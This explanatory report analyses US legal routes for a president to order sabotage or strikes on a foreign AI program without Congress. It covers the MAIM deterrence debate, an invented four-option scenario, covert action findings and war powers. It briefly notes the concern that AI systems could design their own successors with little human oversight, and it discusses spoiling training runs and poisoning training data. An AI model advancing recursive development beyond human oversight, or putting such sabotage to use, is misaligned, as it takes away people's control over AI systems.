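# Legal authority for a US president to act against a foreign AI program without new approval from Congress

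## What could a president order against a foreign AI program, and which laws apply?

A US president can order some operations abroad on standing authority, a power or claimed power that exists before a crisis and needs no new vote in Congress. Presidents have relied on it for secret operations, air strikes and, in January 2026, the capture of a foreign head of state. A president who wanted to stop another country's artificial intelligence (AI) program would look to the same powers. The governing rules are in the Constitution, several statutes and the United Nations Charter, and most predate modern AI by decades.

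The question arises because some strategists expect governments to see a rival's most advanced AI as a threat to their survival. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. They argue that a state that alone held such a system could develop new weapons so fast that its rivals' armies, and perhaps even their nuclear arsenals, would no longer protect them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) says it is "not at all clear" that such a decisive advantage is possible, because a state seeking it would first have to make retaliation bearable. It adds that governments may act on their fear of it while the technical possibility is still in doubt.

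### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. They claimed that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project to keep the rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance. The sabotage could range from hidden interference and cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

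Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival's AI system exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) warns that a developer could hand AI research over to AI systems, which would then design their own successors with little human oversight and turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. In the paper's account, rivals who saw this coming would begin with small acts of sabotage, signal what would provoke larger ones and escalate from there. The paper considers such sabotage feasible today because the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

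Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that they describe such attacks and do not advocate them. But in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney identifies two conclusions in their paper: a forecast that states will behave this way, and a recommendation to make the standoff more stable and more likely. He puts the chance that the forecast comes true at about 25 percent, taking the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur. He gets this figure by multiplying three personal estimates: 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, 60 percent that it would then attack effectively enough to delay the US program by at least six months, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. Delaney notes that the same logic holds with the roles reversed.

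*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's rise, but says it is hard to imagine one over apparently harmless activity in a nuclear-armed country.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not settle the legal basis for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to a legal claim. They write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", which would make sabotage a form of self-defense, but they cite no treaty or statute for this. They expect international norms to move in that direction, which implies that the norms have not yet done so.

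*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is only a draft treaty, so it gives a president no legal basis to act now, but it shows what an explicit one might look like. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence of a banned project could take "Protective Actions", from sanctions up to cyber and military strikes, and the other parties would agree in advance not to treat them as aggression. The draft cites the right of self-defense in the UN Charter and would allow these actions even against states that never signed. But a treaty cannot by itself take away the rights of a state outside it, so a strike on such a state would still need a justification in general international law.

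In their analysis of US law, Patell and Guest ask how Congress could tighten its control over a president who already has powerful AI and might use it for a first strike or a secret operation. A president who feared that a rival would get powerful AI first would rely on the same constitutional clauses and statutes.

### An invented case with four options

The following case is invented, and it keeps the facts constant while the legal routes change. A nuclear-armed rival is training an AGI system at one civilian data center with state backing. US intelligence agencies expect the training to finish in 21 days and to give the rival a decisive military advantage afterwards. They hold this view with moderate confidence. As far as anyone in the US government knows, the rival has no plan to attack the United States. The president's advisers offer four options:

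- **Option A:** The CIA secretly sabotages equipment at the data center.
- **Option B:** A military cyber unit breaks into the data center's network and spoils the training run, the long computation in which the system learns from data.
- **Option C:** US forces fire missiles at the data center and its power supply in a single night. Planners expect about 40 civilian deaths.
- **Option D:** US aircraft bomb many sites connected with the program over ten weeks.

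Several of these facts support different conclusions. Three weeks is little time for a debate in Congress, but it is much longer than the warning time of a missile attack. The target is civilian, even though it is feared for military reasons. The harm depends on what the rival would choose to do with a finished system, which satellite images can't show.

The milder options may also achieve less. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that developers watch a training run closely and can return to the last good saved version after an attack, so the rival might lose only some progress under Option B. Computing hardware spread over many places is also hard to destroy completely with missiles. Option C looks effective in the invented case because there is only one site, but a rival with spare capacity elsewhere would push the president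 toward Option D. MIRI concludes more broadly that sabotage probably delays a project without ending it. This also matters legally, because a government that claims it used force out of necessity will have to explain what the force could accomplish.

### Three layers of law

Any of the four orders would have to satisfy three bodies of law, which ask different things of a president.

The Constitution determines whether the president has the power to give the order. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war. Article II makes the president chief executive and commander in chief, and presidents of both parties have read it as allowing them to use limited force without approval from Congress.

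Congress can add to the president's power by statute, for example through an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), a law that approves force against named or described enemies. It can also attach conditions. Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, a covert action, meaning an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the US role is meant to stay hidden, requires a finding, which is the president's signed determination that the action is necessary. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a report to Congress within 48 hours of certain uses of force and sets a 60-day limit on unauthorized "hostilities", a word Congress left undefined. Option D would last 70 days, so it would exceed that limit if it counted as unauthorized hostilities.

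The UN Charter prohibits the United States from using force against another state unless that state consents, the Security Council approves, or the force is in self-defense against an armed attack. An operation that falls short of force may still break the international law rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself.

An order can pass one of these tests and fail another. On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on his country. Justice Department lawyers had advised that the president could order the raid under the Constitution. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, they accepted that the raid would be a use of force but treated the UN Charter as not binding on the president in this context. The television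 station KEYT reports that they drew heavily on a 1989 opinion by William Barr, then a senior Justice Department lawyer, who had concluded that a president may order arrests abroad even in breach of international law. Their advice therefore left open whether the raid was lawful under international law.

An operation can also comply with international law but violate US law. *Attacking Big Data*, by Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, published by the Lieber Institute, considers whether the United States could corrupt the data on which Chinese AI systems train. It concludes that such an operation would probably not amount to force and, with careful design, need not break the rule against intervention. But if the CIA carried out the operation as a covert action without a presidential finding, the president would violate a US statute even if the operation did not amount to force under the UN Charter.

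The penalties also differ. If a president violates the Constitution or a statute, Congress can hold hearings, withhold money or impeach, but US courts have usually declined to rule on the use of force. The consequences of violating the Charter come mainly from abroad. Other states may protest or take countermeasures, and allies may refuse the use of their bases or stop sharing intelligence. The law professor Thomas Lee argues in *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* that this makes even the procedural duties worth following. For example, a state that claims self-defense must notify the Security Council, and a letter is an easy way to show allies that the United States takes its obligations seriously.

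### Who decides inside the executive branch

Government lawyers apply these laws before any judge or member of Congress sees the plan. Option A would go first to CIA lawyers, and the other three options to Pentagon lawyers. The legal adviser to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and military policy, would collect the agencies' views. Questions that are new or divide the agencies usually then go to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small Justice Department office.

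OLC gets its authority from the Attorney General, on whose behalf it acts. By statute, department heads can ask the Attorney General for opinions on questions of law, and an executive order also sends legal disputes between agencies to the Attorney General. The Justice Department explains that its regulations delegate the writing of these opinions to OLC. The department's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* describes OLC's core function as giving "controlling advice" to executive officials, and agencies treat OLC's opinions as binding.

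The opinions also protect the people who carry out an order. Attorneys general hesitate to prosecute officials for following earlier OLC advice, because doing so would make their own administration's OLC advice worthless. According to Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, this is why every White House that comes near a criminal prohibition wants a supportive opinion, although the president's own approval technically ranks higher. The officers who would launch Option C would know that about 40 civilians would probably die, so they would have good reason to ask for an opinion.

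The Maduro raid shows how quickly legal review and military action can follow one another. Officials briefed OLC on the plan on December 22, 2025. According to WTOP's *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026), the office dated its 22-page opinion the next day and addressed it to the legal adviser of the National Security Council. The raid took place eleven days later. JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026) identifies the drafter as Elliot Gaiser, the assistant attorney general in charge of the office. The public saw the opinion, heavily redacted, only after the raid. The 21 days in the invented case would be enough time for the same sequence.

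The lawyers worked quickly, but they relied on facts that other officials gave them. They acknowledged that the intelligence on Maduro's ties to armed groups was "somewhat contradictory". According to Just Security's analysis, the office's earlier opinions had determined whether an operation was constitutional, but this time the lawyers wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that it was. In an opinion on the AI case, OLC could likewise assume that the system will be ready in 21 days and will prove decisive, and advise that a president who finds these things to be true may act. The president alone would then judge whether moderate confidence is enough.

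The opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) aren't binding outside the executive branch. When a president wants to strike without Congress's approval, OLC asks whether the action serves a national interest and stays short of "war in the constitutional sense". According to Just Security, neither the courts nor Congress has ever endorsed that test, but neither has strongly opposed it.

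### The Youngstown categories

Judges and executive lawyers sort claims of presidential power with a scheme that dates from 1952. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result. In a separate opinion, which the Court later adopted as its usual framework, he measured the president's power by what Congress had done:

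- **Congress has approved the action, expressly or by implication.** Presidential power is then at its greatest. Example: attacks on al-Qaeda under the AUMF of September 2001.
- **Congress has neither approved nor refused.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer may depend more on events than on legal theory. Example: Abraham Lincoln's suspension in 1861 of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention before a judge, two years before Congress gave its approval.
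- **Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication.** Presidential power is "at its lowest ebb", and the president prevails only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress. Example: Truman's seizure of the mills, a remedy that Congress had considered and rejected in 1947.

Lawyers generally accept the scheme but disagree about where an operation belongs in it, because Congress often leaves its will unclear. A statute that regulates covert action could count as approval of Option A or only as a set of conditions on it. Congress's years of silence after earlier air strikes may or may not count as consent to Option C. Option D's place in the scheme might change once the 60-day limit of the War Powers Resolution has passed.

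The table matches each option to the legal routes that a president's lawyers would have to examine.

| Option | Routes in US law | Questions in international law |
|---|---|---|
| A: CIA sabotage | Covert action finding under 50 U.S.C. 3093 | Intervention; use of force |
| B: Military cyber operation | Authority for clandestine military operations (concealed, whether or not the government would later acknowledge them); otherwise a covert action finding | Intervention; use of force |
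| C: One-night strike | Article II; an existing AUMF; reporting under the War Powers Resolution | Self-defense against an armed attack; protection of civilians |
| D: Ten-week air campaign | Article II; an existing AUMF; the 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution | Self-defense against an armed attack; protection of civilians |

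## Can the president order secret sabotage through a covert action finding?

The president can probably order Option A through a covert action finding. Congress wrote 50 U.S.C. 3093 for operations of this kind. It assumed that presidents order covert action and set out what they must do first, without listing what the CIA may do. A president who signs the finding and informs the required members of Congress can go ahead without a vote.

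### How Congress came to require findings

Before 1974, presidents could approve secret operations orally and later deny knowing about them. That year, after press reports on CIA activity in Chile, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations other than intelligence gathering unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress "in a timely fashion".

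The Iran-Contra affair exposed gaps in the rules on findings. In November 1985 the CIA helped ship missiles to Iran before any finding covered the operation. President Ronald Reagan then signed one to approve the help retroactively, and his national security adviser, John Poindexter, later tore it up. On January 17, 1986, Reagan signed another finding authorizing the secret transfer of missiles to Iran (Congressional Research Service 2006). He told the CIA's director, William Casey, to keep it from Congress, and members learned of the sales from the press ten months later.

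Casey already had an informal agreement with the Senate intelligence committee on how he would report covert actions. Several months after the secret Iran finding, he reportedly agreed to an addendum that promised to notify senators before the CIA first supplied significant military equipment in an ongoing operation. After the scandal, Congress wanted binding rules, and in August 1991 it passed the present statute, which requires written findings and forbids retroactive ones.

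### What the president must sign

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Because the definition depends on intent, an operation that later leaks is still a covert action. Option A fits this definition because the CIA would sabotage the data center to keep the rival from gaining a military advantage.

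The definition excludes several kinds of activity, including those whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. CIA officers therefore would not need a finding to study the data center and recruit an employee to describe its equipment, but they would need one before paying that employee to break anything. The definition also excludes "traditional" military activities, which matters mostly for Option B.

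In the finding, the president must determine that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. The statute sets no standard of proof for either point, so the president could base the finding on a judgment, held with moderate confidence, that the rival's system will prove decisive.

The finding must also name every department or agency that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. It must indicate whether the president expects an outside party, such as an allied intelligence service or a private company, to play a significant role. If the CIA planned to have an ally's agents enter the data center in place of its own officers, the finding would have to disclose the use of outsiders but not necessarily identify them.

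A finding must be in writing unless the United States has to act immediately and there is no time to prepare one. In that case, officials must make a written record of the president's decision when it is made and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. Apart from this exception, a president cannot use a finding to approve something that has already happened, the way Reagan did in 1985.

50 U.S.C. 3094 enforces these rules by barring agencies from spending money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding. The CIA can draw on its Reserve for Contingencies, a fund for unplanned operations, but its director must first notify the appropriate committees of Congress. An agency may also shift money from a lower-priority intelligence activity if it notifies the committees. Either way, the president can pay for Option A without a new appropriation.

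Two lesser rules would also apply. The president must have a written plan for responding if the operation becomes public. No covert action may aim to influence American politics, opinion or media, so the CIA could not pair the sabotage with a secret campaign to convince Americans of the danger.

### Why a finding can breach a treaty

A finding may not authorize a violation of the Constitution or of "any statute of the United States". This restriction omits treaties, including the UN Charter, and customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. Executive branch lawyers take the omission to mean that a breach of international law does not by itself invalidate a finding. In 2013, before she became the CIA's general counsel, Caroline Krass told senators in written answers that the United States complies with international law in covert action "to the extent possible".

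This reading faces a constitutional objection. Article VI of the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, and Article II obliges the president to see that the laws are faithfully executed. On that view, a finding that broke the Charter would also break the Constitution. The Justice Department's OLC once accepted part of the premise. Its 1980 opinion, *Presidential Power to Use the Armed Forces Abroad Without Statutory Authorization*, describes treaties and customary international law as "part of our law" and treats them as a source of presidential power to act abroad. By William Barr's 1989 opinion, on which the Maduro lawyers drew, the office was unwilling to treat the same law as a limit.

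Inside the executive branch, the Charter would probably not stop Option A, although the rival could still call the sabotage unlawful intervention or force. Some treaty rules do bind a president because Congress has enacted them as statutes. For example, a finding cannot authorize torture because torture abroad is a federal crime.

### Who in Congress learns of it, and when

The president must normally report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation begins. The committees can then ask for documents and for the operation's legal basis.

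In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may tell only eight members of Congress about the finding, known as the Gang of Eight: the chairs and senior minority members of the two committees, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The president must give them written reasons for the restriction. The other committee members are told that the finding exists but receive only a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either show those members the finding or explain in writing to the eight leaders why it has to stay restricted.

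If the president gives Congress no advance notice, the statute requires the president to inform the full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress set no deadline. During Iran-Contra, OLC advised that the phrase left the president almost unlimited discretion over when to notify Congress. In a 1989 letter to the Senate committee, President George H. W. Bush said he expected to give notice within a few days in such cases, but he reserved a constitutional right to wait longer.

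It is also unclear whether the duty applies after the president has briefed the eight leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) interprets the statute to mean that it does. But the statute's text ties the duty to findings that the president has reported neither to the full committees nor to the eight, which could leave the other members waiting 180 days or longer, well beyond the end of a 21-day crisis.

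None of these people can veto the operation. Under section 3091 of the U.S. Code, nothing in the subchapter requires committee approval before an intelligence activity starts. Members who object can argue with the president in private or ask Congress to deny the money. If Congress did, section 3094 would stop the agencies from paying for the operation out of other funds. But denying the money requires legislation, which the president could veto, and Option A would probably be over before Congress finished.

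### How a finding becomes a standing authority

Section 3093 sets no expiration date for findings. The CIA can keep working under one for years, and it remains in force under the next president unless he or she cancels it. To widen or redirect a finding, the president usually amends it with a shorter document called a memorandum of notification.

The intelligence committees, or the eight leaders, must receive written notice of any significant change to an approved operation and of any "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. To decide whether a step is a significant undertaking, the president must consider whether it risks lives, expands existing authority, costs a great deal, endangers intelligence sources or could seriously damage diplomatic relations if it came out. Sabotaging a nuclear power's most valued technical project would meet at least the last test. An existing finding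 could therefore authorize Option A, but the president would still have to notify the committees or the eight leaders of the new use.

The best-documented example dates from September 2001. CIA director George Tenet asked for wider powers against al-Qaeda four days after the September 11 attacks. President George W. Bush signed a memorandum of notification two days later, according to emptywheel's *George Tenet’s Bureaucratic CYA* (2012), which draws on Tenet's memoir. According to *Approved Interogation Program*, a declassified government briefing paper, the memorandum allowed the CIA to capture and detain terrorists who posed a serious threat of violence to Americans or were planning attacks, along with their supporters. The CIA had previously lacked the power to detain them.

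CIA guidance from 2015, quoted in a records request by the ACLU (2015), declassified the fact that the memorandum had authorized the agency's detention and interrogation program. Most of the memorandum remains secret, and the public knows about its provisions on killing only from press reports and memoirs.

The program also shows how far an agency can stretch a broad text. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the September 2001 authorities neither authorized nor contemplated coercive interrogation, yet the CIA treated the memorandum as the basis for a coercive interrogation program. If a finding allowed the CIA to "delay" a rival's military AI, the agency could similarly expand its operations from damaging equipment to targeting suppliers and staff.

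The finding on Venezuela is more recent and less well documented. On October 15, 2025, President Donald Trump said that he had authorized the CIA to take covert action there. He gave two reasons, an influx of released prisoners and an influx of drugs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025). The Daily Herald's *Trump says he has authorized covert CIA action in Venezuela* reports that he declined to say whether the CIA could overthrow Maduro. SAN's *Trump signals escalation of US conflict with Venezuela* relays a *New York Times* account that the classified finding authorized lethal operations in Venezuela and the Caribbean.

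In late December a drone struck a dock on the Venezuelan coast. Trump said publicly that the United States had hit a loading area for drug boats, but he would not say who carried out the strike. Two unnamed people told the Associated Press that it was the CIA, according to Michigan Public's *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025). The agency and the White House declined to comment. The report adds that Trump may have expected lawmakers to scrutinize a CIA strike less than a military one.

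If the account is right, a president has recently used a finding for an open explosion on another state's territory, which is more violent than Option A. But Venezuela could do little to retaliate. The president's public remarks are also hard to reconcile with a statute that defines covert action as activity in which the US intends its role to remain unacknowledged. A president who announced the data center sabotage in the same way would give the rival proof of US responsibility and a reason to respond.

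### Stuxnet as a precedent for technical sabotage

The closest known precedent for Option A is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2009 that George W. Bush had told Israel of new covert action to sabotage Iran's nuclear work. In 2012 Sanger reported, citing unnamed officials, that Bush had begun the Stuxnet operation together with Israel and that Barack Obama had accelerated it. The US government has never publicly confirmed its role, and no finding for the operation has become public, so the public record does not prove that Bush used the section 3093 procedure, though he may well have.

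According to Sanger, the sabotage temporarily disabled almost 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 centrifuges Iran was then running. Officials estimated it had delayed the program by 18 months to two years. Outside experts doubted this because Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. The worm also spread from Natanz to computers in other countries. Agencies must report this kind of "significant failure" to the intelligence committees.

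Stuxnet is better evidence of political practice than of law. Presidents of both parties apparently thought they had the power to sabotage a foreign technical program, but Congress never voted on it and no court ruled on it. The operation also took years to prepare, whereas the president in the invented case has three weeks. Without an agent or other access already in place, the CIA might be unable to carry out a lawful order in time.

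### Would the assassination ban protect AI researchers?

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, forbids anyone working for the US government or on its behalf to engage in assassination or conspire to do so. The ban would matter if a president's advisers suggested killing a few leading researchers, which they might argue would delay the program more than breaking equipment. President Gerald Ford issued the first such ban in 1976, after Senate investigators uncovered CIA plots against Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders.

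The order does not define assassination, and later administrations have read the word narrowly. In an influential 1989 memorandum, W. Hays Parks, a lawyer for the US Army, argued that killing a lawful military target in war, or a person who poses a threat in self-defense, is not assassination. When Obama's Justice Department approved the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda in Yemen, its lawyers likewise reasoned that the ban does not cover a lawful killing in self-defense.

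Parks also argued that the civilian scientists who built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project contributed so much to the war that an enemy could lawfully have attacked them. A government lawyer could compare AI researchers to those scientists, but the comparison is weak in the invented case because there is no war and the rival has no known plan to attack. Secretly killing researchers in those conditions is close to the ordinary meaning of assassination, and the ban would probably cover it.

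The protection is still thin, because a president can amend an executive order. Section 3093 forbids findings that breach statutes or the Constitution but does not mention executive orders. Criminal law may be the firmer barrier, since federal law punishes conspiracies formed in the United States to murder people abroad. In the al-Awlaki case, OLC concluded that this law does not apply to officials who kill with lawful authority. Authority to kill the researchers would depend on a claim of self-defense that the facts hardly support.

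Option A, as planned, targets equipment, so a technician's accidental death would not be an assassination. However, a significant risk of death is one of the factors that trigger notice to Congress.

### Does the War Powers Resolution reach the CIA?

The War Powers Resolution applies to the "introduction of United States Armed Forces" into hostilities or certain other situations. The CIA is a civilian agency, so its operations could be exempt from the resolution's reporting requirement and 60-day limit. Senator Thomas Eagleton of Missouri noticed this gap while the Senate was debating the bill.

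On July 20, 1973, Eagleton proposed to treat anyone working for, or under contract to, a US agency as a member of the armed forces if that person fought in a foreign country or advised forces that were fighting there. According to the Congressional Record (1973), he feared that presidents would turn to covert operations to avoid the new procedures. William Colby, the nominee for CIA director, had recently explained the agency's secret war in Laos by telling a Senate committee that "it was important that the U.S. not be officially involved in the war."

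Senators Jacob Javits and Edmund Muskie, who supported the bill, opposed the amendment. They argued that CIA matters belonged to other committees and that adding it might provoke a presidential veto. Javits also thought the amendment was unnecessary, because the CIA had some agents with "rifles and pistols" but no force that could start a war. The Senate rejected the amendment.

OLC concluded from that vote, in its 1980 opinion, that the resolution did not cover CIA employees, CIA contractors, or soldiers on loan to the CIA and under its control. In 1983 the Justice Department withdrew the part about soldiers. Theodore Olson, then head of OLC, reread the debate and found that the senators had been arguing about civilians. He found no remark to support the claim that soldiers would fall outside the resolution by working for the CIA. He left the exemption for civilians in place.

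This makes the choice of personnel legally important. If CIA employees and contractors carry out Option A, executive lawyers will probably say that the War Powers Resolution does not apply. If the CIA borrows special operations troops, as it did for the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the resolution may apply. Its reporting duty also covers troops who enter a foreign country "while equipped for combat", even if nobody fires at them. OLC's 1980 opinion may offer the executive a way to avoid this duty too, since it interprets the rule as meant for "significant bodies of military personnel", and a few saboteurs would hardly qualify.

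Javits's factual argument is weaker now. An agency that can reportedly destroy a dock by drone has more than rifles and pistols, and Stuxnet suggests that a secret operation can damage a strategic program without any troops. But Eagleton's loophole remains open, because the Senate rejected the wider wording and the text has not changed since.

### Option A hour by hour

The following timetable assumes that the CIA already has access to the data center. The times are invented. The statute sets only the order of some steps and a 48-hour limit for turning a spoken decision into a written finding. A signature within two days is realistic, judging by Tenet's request in September 2001.

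| Time | What happens | What the law allows or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The president asks the CIA for a plan and a draft finding. | The CIA may gather intelligence on the site but may not spend money on the sabotage. |
| Hours 1 to 12 | CIA lawyers draft the finding and planners estimate the risk of deaths and exposure. | The draft must name the participating agencies and disclose any planned significant role for outsiders. |
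| Hours 12 to 30 | The National Security Council's legal adviser collects objections from other departments. OLC settles disputes. | The operation may not violate the Constitution or a statute. |
| Hour 36 | The president signs. | The CIA may now spend available money on the operation, with any notice that section 3094 requires. |
| Hours 36 to 42 | The White House sends the finding to the intelligence committees or the eight leaders. | The report must arrive before the operation begins, unless the president withholds prior notice. |
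| Hour 48 | The CIA starts the operation. | No member of Congress has to approve it. |
| Afterwards | The CIA reports results, failures and significant changes. | Restricted access needs fresh written reasons after 180 days. |

A president who needed to act faster could give a spoken order. An aide would have to record it at once, and the written finding would be due within 48 hours. This would be hard to justify in the hypothetical case, because three weeks remain before the training ends, which is enough time to prepare a document of a few pages. The emergency clause would fit better if new intelligence showed that the system would be finished that night.

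It is harder to predict whom the president would tell in Congress. A leak could let the rival move its equipment or tighten its security, so the president would have a plausible reason to tell only the eight leaders. Telling nobody would be harder to justify, because officials can brief eight people in an afternoon. It would also be politically risky, because if the rival retaliated, the leaders of both parties could truthfully say that the president had excluded them from a decision that endangered the country.

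Much of this timetable would be shorter if a suitable finding already existed. A president could sign one years before any crisis, for example to slow the rival's military use of AI, giving the CIA time to recruit agents and gain access. After the 21-day warning, the president would need only a memorandum of notification to direct the operation at one data center. Findings are classified, so the public would not know that this one existed.

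### Can a finding authorize an act of war?

Critics of covert warfare argue that a presidential finding cannot authorize an operation that amounts to war, because only Congress can declare war. They can also cite the clause that lets Congress grant letters of marque and reprisal, which once licensed private ships to attack a foreign state's vessels. The law professor Jules Lobel argued in 1986 that the clause covers modern secret paramilitary operations, because the framers wanted Congress to decide on small, deniable hostilities as well as open war.

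On this view, section 3093 does not help the president, because it regulates covert action without approving any particular use of force. The War Powers Resolution also forbids inferring authority to send the armed forces into hostilities from a statute that does not expressly grant it, so the president would not be able to cite section 3093 as approval for a secret military campaign. This rule has less effect on a CIA operation without soldiers, because the resolution covers only the armed forces.

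The executive branch would answer that a single act of sabotage is not war in the constitutional sense. In its 1980 opinion, it maintained that the limits on presidential power depend largely on historical practice and relations with Congress, and it listed many uses of force that Congress had not approved in advance. Government lawyers can add that Congress has done more to provide for covert action than for most military operations. Congress has defined covert action to include influence on "military conditions abroad", created a procedure for it and funded the agency that carries it out. The lawyers would say this amounts to at least implied approval under the *Youngstown* framework.

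That reply is persuasive for sabotage that damages equipment in one building and kills nobody, but it becomes weaker as the expected violence grows. If the covert action procedure covered everything the president preferred to keep secret, a finding could replace a declaration of war whenever the United States hoped to avoid blame, and nothing in the statute suggests that Congress intended this. The argument from practice is also weaker here, because Congress can acquiesce only in what it knows about, and sometimes only eight members know of a covert action.

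Option A is a harder case than its modest physical damage suggests because the rival has nuclear weapons. When OLC asks whether an operation amounts to war, it also considers how likely the operation is to escalate. The president's lawyers would need an estimate of whether the rival would discover who had sabotaged the data center and whether it would respond with force. They would get that estimate from the intelligence agencies, including the CIA, which had proposed the sabotage.

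## When can the military act in secret without a finding?

The armed forces can carry out a secret operation without a finding if it counts as a "traditional military activity". This exception to the covert action statute also covers routine support for such activities. It originally depended on open fighting, but in 2018 Congress extended it to clandestine cyber operations. A president could therefore probably order Option B without a finding, but would still need another source of legal authority to order it.

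### The three criteria of 1991

The statute does not define "traditional military activities". Lawyers rely instead on the 1991 conference report, in which negotiators from the House and Senate explained the final text. The version in the Congressional Record sets out three criteria:

- Military personnel carry out the activity under the direction and control of a US military commander.
- The activity precedes and relates to hostilities involving US forces, which are either under way or anticipated.
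- The US role in the overall operation is apparent, or the government will acknowledge it.

Under the negotiators' narrow definition, hostilities are "anticipated" only if the National Command Authorities (the president and the secretary of defense) have approved both the activity and operational planning for hostilities, so a general fear of war is not enough. The third criterion applies to the operation as a whole, so troops could secretly disable a radar station before an air strike that the president planned to announce.

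Option B would meet only the first criterion. A commander would direct it, but there are no hostilities and the president would want to hide the US role. Option B could meet all three if the president had already approved planning for Option C, meant to acknowledge that strike, and used the cyber operation to prepare for it. The negotiators wrote that they did not intend to exclude from the definition anything previously understood as covert action. Presidents had used the CIA for peacetime sabotage long before 1991, so this weighs against treating Option B as traditional military activity under the old test.

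Preparations for a military operation are harder to classify. In 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee tried to separate routine support from support that needs a finding. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee regarded storing equipment in the target country, or renting property there from unsuspecting owners, as routine. It thought secretly recruiting foreign nationals to take part needed a finding, because that was already an attempt to influence events abroad.

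The Pentagon uses a broader label, "operational preparation of the environment", for work that makes a later mission possible. The House Intelligence Committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon applied the label wherever there was "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation". The committee raised the problem again in 2016. The label could cover almost any intrusion into a rival's networks, because almost any could help in some future war.

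### Why the label matters

Officials often call the two routes Title 10 and Title 50, after the parts of the U.S. Code that deal with the armed forces and with national security, including intelligence. The same intrusion into a data center would have different consequences under each.

| | Covert action | Clandestine military cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The president, in a finding | The president or the secretary of defense |
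| Who in Congress is told | The intelligence committees or the eight leaders | The armed services and appropriations committees |
| When they are told | Normally before the operation | Within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation |

When the president acts through the military, members of Congress therefore lose their best chance to object in advance. The president also does not have to sign a document taking personal responsibility.

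In *A New Framework for Cyber Operations*, Watford (2023) considers the usual division between military activity and intelligence collection outdated because the two are hard to tell apart in cyberspace. A team that has hacked into the data center to study it may need only a new order to damage the training run. The institutions also overlap, since one officer has long led both the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, and Cyber Command, which conducts the military's cyber operations.

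### The bin Laden raid as a choice of route

The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011 shows that planners can sometimes choose an operation's legal label. Navy SEALs carried it out under Vice Admiral William McRaven, head of the Joint Special Operations Command, but Leon Panetta, then CIA director, described it as a "title 50" covert operation in PBS NewsHour's *CIA Chief Panetta Obama Made Gutsy Decision on Bin Laden Raid*. Panetta said that the president's order went to him and that he commanded the mission, although he called McRaven "the real commander".

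Chesney (2012) writes in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* that Panetta's description of the chain of command probably confused some viewers. By default, federal law runs the military chain of command from the president through the secretary of defense, whom Panetta left out. But the president may direct otherwise, and may also assign a covert action to the military. The Congressional Research Service notes that Michael Morell, Panetta's deputy at the time, later called the raid a covert action under a military chain of command.

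The raid could probably have met the 1991 criteria as well. A military officer directed it, the United States had been fighting al-Qaeda since 2001, and President Barack Obama announced the result the same night. One advantage of planning it as a covert action may have been that the government could try to keep a failed mission secret. Panetta told McRaven to leave at once if bin Laden was not there.

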